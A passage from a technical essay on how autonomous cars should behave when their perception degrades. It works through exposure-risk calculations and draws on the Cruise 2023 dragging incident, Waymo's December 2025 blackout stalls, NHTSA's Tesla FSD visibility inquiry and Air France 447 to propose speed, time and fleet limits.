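Lower speed reduces *k*. Suppose pedestrians step into the road at random times and places, and the car can avoid everyone except those who appear within its stopping distance. The number of unavoidable conflicts per hour is then proportional to that distance. The next table assumes a delay of 0.4 s, braking at 6 m/s² and *k* = 10 at 15 m/s. The last column gives the amount of normal driving time that carries the same risk as a 2 km trip to the depot.

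| Speed | Stopping distance | *k* | Time for 2 km | Equivalent normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 24.75 m | 10 | 133 s | 22 min |
| 10 m/s | 12.3 m | 5.0 | 200 s | 17 min |
| 5 m/s | 4.1 m | 1.65 | 400 s | 11 min |

Driving at 5 m/s cuts the hourly risk by more than 80% but only halves the risk of the trip, because the trip takes three times as long. Any remaining collisions would also be less severe. This estimate leaves out the drivers behind, who may run into a slow car or overtake it dangerously, so 5 m/s may suit a residential street but not a main road.

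### The risk of stopping at once

An immediate stop keeps *f* close to zero but transfers some of the risk to following traffic. Suppose another car follows the example car at the same 15 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of at least 6.75 m if the example car brakes at 3 m/s², and 22.5 m if it brakes at 6 m/s². With a gap of 15 m, or one second, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 9 m/s if both brake at 6 m/s².

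If the car stops in its lane, it remains an obstacle until someone moves it. The slow trip to the depot carries as much risk as 11 minutes of normal driving, so stopping is safer only if braking and waiting in the lane carry less risk in total. That seems likely on a quiet, straight street and unlikely just beyond a bend on a fast road.

There is little direct evidence on this risk. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an evaluation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Those cars had a driver who could respond, so the finding is weak evidence about a driverless car that stops in a lane and stays there.

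### Cruise, October 2023

Moving out of the lane can be more dangerous than stopping in it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s), stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman warns that the reports are partly redacted and that readers should assume they show Cruise in the best possible light.

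| Time from impact | Event | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 s | The car stops tracking the pedestrian reliably | Perception |
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane, and immediate braking would avoid her | Perception and response |
| −0.25 s | The car commands braking because it detects occupied space ahead | Late response |
| 0 s | The car hits her and classifies the impact as a side collision | Perception |
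| 1.78 s | The car stops | None |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Response |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode | None |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest | Slow response |

The car braked for an object in its path even though it had already stopped classifying that object as a pedestrian. This supports using a detector that ignores object classes. A later degraded mode also limited the harm, since the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 m. But that mode was supposed to stop the car immediately, and it took 3 s to do so.

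Cruise's software made the car pull over after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending on the type of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a robotaxi that had struck a pedestrian pulled over because the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software also did not detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

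Better perception might have prevented the dragging, but a simpler rule would have prevented it despite both errors, by keeping the car still after any impact until a person had checked around and under it. The wait could have been short, because remote staff connected within 5 s and could see and hear what had happened, though the car was already moving by then. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic.

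The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so a monitor looking only for malfunctions would have reported nothing. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. An operator is unlikely to discover such a flaw through ordinary test driving, so it has to stage the situations that follow a collision, including a person under the car.

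Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move off quickly because people had criticized earlier robotaxis for blocking streets. Two years later, Waymo's cars caused the opposite problem in the same city.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so their perception was mostly adequate. The trouble came from the cars' practice of sometimes requesting confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, as a precaution.

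In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals failed at about noon without causing notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars had stopped in the middle of intersections and that other drivers had to swerve around them.

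Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis therefore seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo also says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

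According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At least 63 cars needed manual retrieval. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

The exposure model can't represent many cars being degraded at once. If each of 800 cars spends 1% of its time in degraded mode, the average risk is the same whether those periods are spread out or coincide. About eight cars are degraded at any moment if the periods are spread out evenly, but all 800 are degraded together 1% of the time if they coincide.

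### When every car asks at once

Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which works only if few cars need help at once.

A simple calculation, again an original sketch, shows how quickly such a system overloads. Let *n* be the number of cars in the affected area, *a* the number of agents, *h* the time an agent spends on each request, and *d* the time a car drives between requests. When all the agents are busy, they finish *a*/*h* requests per second, so each car gets an answer every *n*·*h*/*a* seconds. The car spends *d* of those seconds driving and the rest stationary. The time *w* from a request to its answer is therefore:

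*w* = *n*·*h*/*a* − *d*

The agents become overloaded when *n* exceeds *a*(*d* + *h*)/*h*, where *n* is the number of cars, *a* is the number of agents, *d* is the driving time between a car's requests, and *h* is the time an agent needs to handle one request. Suppose all 70 agents can help one city, an agent handles each request in 30 s, and each car drives for 60 s between dark signals that it asks about. The limit is then 210 cars. With 800 cars, each request takes 283 s, or nearly five minutes, including the wait for an agent. Some requests would be delayed even below the limit because they sometimes bunch together at random.

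The operator would need 267 agents to serve 800 cars without a growing queue. It could instead have each car request confirmation at only one dark signal in ten, which raises *d* to 600 s and the limit to 1,470 cars. Waymo has taken the second approach. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. Reducing requests is safe only if the cars judge the unconfirmed crossings correctly, so the operator has to test those crossings separately.

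Having enough remote agents may not prevent gridlock. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answer requests matters. If they answer in order of arrival, they could clear a car to move while another still blocks it. Smith adds that a power cut could disable wireless networks, leaving the cars without remote help. Smith considers level 3 arguably a better classification than level 4 for a car that waits in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't.

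### What remote staff can do

Remote staff usually advise the car instead of driving it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, gives average one-way delays from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. Waymo reported 150 ms for its agents in the United States and 250 ms for those overseas. With a one-way delay of 250 ms, the example car travels 7.5 m while a picture reaches the agent and an answer returns, not counting the time the agent needs to understand the scene.

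Remote assistance is too slow for the 0.4 s in which the car must detect a failure and switch to its fallback. It can help a stationary car decide what to do next, but the car must be able to stop safely without it. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a remote agent in time.

Advice from remote workers can also be wrong. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but the same report cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car with impaired perception has the greatest need for advice but is less able to check it, which makes the advice a less reliable safeguard.

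None of the companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, a regulator can't estimate *d* or work out how many cars a given number of agents could support in an emergency.

### A driver who receives no warning

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and a supervising human driver. Separate software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the software does this in time.

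NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Besides the perception problem of the cameras' poor view, the monitor failed to alert drivers in time for them to respond.

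Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the agency doesn't say how often FSD drove in such conditions without crashing. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and the defect is still an allegation.

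A letter that NHTSA sent to Tesla in July asks for measurements that any assessor could use. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) divides the sequence into several intervals:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
- from detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

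Recording only the last interval would make a late alert look acceptable whenever the system stayed engaged for a few seconds afterwards.

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla also covers a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the website Electrek.

### Air France 447

A prompt alert doesn't ensure a correct response. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigator, the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to the simpler "alternate law".

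Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back, but alternate law removes that protection. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet while losing speed. The other pilot read out the message announcing alternate law, but the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, even though the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 s. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

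The aircraft lost airspeed data for only about a minute and remained flyable. The fallback worked as designed, but the crew did not respond correctly when the aircraft suddenly behaved differently. They were in turbulence at night and had little practice flying it by hand at that altitude.

The stall warning also became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the data became valid again and the warning returned, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the alarm.

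When a car hands control to a person, its alert should state what to do and which protection is missing, as in "Brake now: the car can't see ahead." A message such as "degraded mode" describes only the software's state, so the driver has to work out the consequences. The alert should continue even if the sensor data become too poor to evaluate. The car should also start slowing down without waiting for the driver, because someone who has been supervising passively may still respond too late, as the operator of Uber's test car did in 2018.

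### Speed, area and time limits

The limits on degraded driving should depend on which fallback is active. These values suit the example car:

| Perception in use | Speed | Permitted movement | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman predictor alone | No acceleration | Continue on the current path | 0.4 s |
| Geometric detector | Falling to zero | Stop in the lane, before a junction if possible | 5.4 s |
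| Frozen model, after a software fault | Falling to 5 m/s, then zero | Pull over at the kerb | 15.4 s |
| Frozen model, with permission to continue | 5 m/s | Approved local streets to a depot | 400 s |
| None | Falling to zero | Brake in the lane at 6 m/s² or harder | 2.9 s |

The geometric detector's row applies only if the car was already driving within that detector's speed limit for the chosen braking rate. After any impact, the car instead stays where it is until a person has checked that nobody is underneath or close to it.

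The exposure model gives the maximum duration. If *b* is the largest acceptable increase in average risk and *M* the average driving time between entries into degraded mode, the time limit is:

*t* = *b*·*M*/(*k* − 1)

With *b* = 1%, *M* = 100 hours and *k* = 10, the limit is 400 s. With *k* = 1.65, the value estimated for 5 m/s, the limit would be about 92 minutes, but that value of *k* comes from a rough model of pedestrians stepping out. An operator without better evidence should use *k* = 10 even at low speed. The resulting 400 s is just enough for the 2 km trip to the depot. If the car enters degraded mode every 10 hours instead of every 100, the limit falls to 40 s, and the operator should repair the cause instead of relying on the fallback.

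The time limit has to apply to the fault, not just to the current trip, or the car could reset the limit by parking briefly. Once the car reaches the depot, it should stay there until someone has repaired the fault and tested the primary, the fallback and the switch.

Limiting where a fleet drives can also protect it when the cars don't detect their own errors. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. A video also showed a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which a patrol car holds back traffic in every lane. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and that the California halt was its second in the state that year.

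The restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The cars still run on local roads, so the fleet as a whole has degraded gracefully. But keeping cars out of an area removes only the risks specific to that area. Local streets also have intersections where people direct traffic by hand, which Waymo's November recalls covered too.

### Signals to people and limits for the fleet

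Several groups need to know that a car is degraded, and their needs differ. Drivers behind need brake lights and hazard lights as soon as the car begins to slow. Passengers need to know whether to stay seated and how to get out. Remote staff need to know the type of failure, the fallback in use and the time left, and they need live video that includes the area close to the car. Emergency services need a way to move the car and a phone line that someone answers, separate from the queue for routine requests.

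The operator should also limit how many cars can need help at once. It can use the formula above to calculate how many cars its agents can support during a blackout, excluding agents who are busy with other cities, and keep fewer cars than that in any one area. If requests start to rise sharply, the operator should stop sending cars into the area and park those already there while traffic is still moving. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

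A car that expects to need confirmation should request it before reaching the junction, and enter only when it has an answer and room to leave on the far side. If no answer comes within a set time, it should use only its own perception to pull over somewhere safe. Cars waiting at the kerb still need attention, but they leave the road open to an ambulance.

Parking space limits how many cars can pull over at once. If 200 cars in a district try to park at the same time and there is room for only 120, the other 80 will stop in traffic. The operator should reserve places in advance and send the cars back to the depot in groups, as Waymo eventually did. It should also rehearse the procedure with the city, including with the mobile network down, because a plan that depends on sending every car an instruction would then fail for all of them together.
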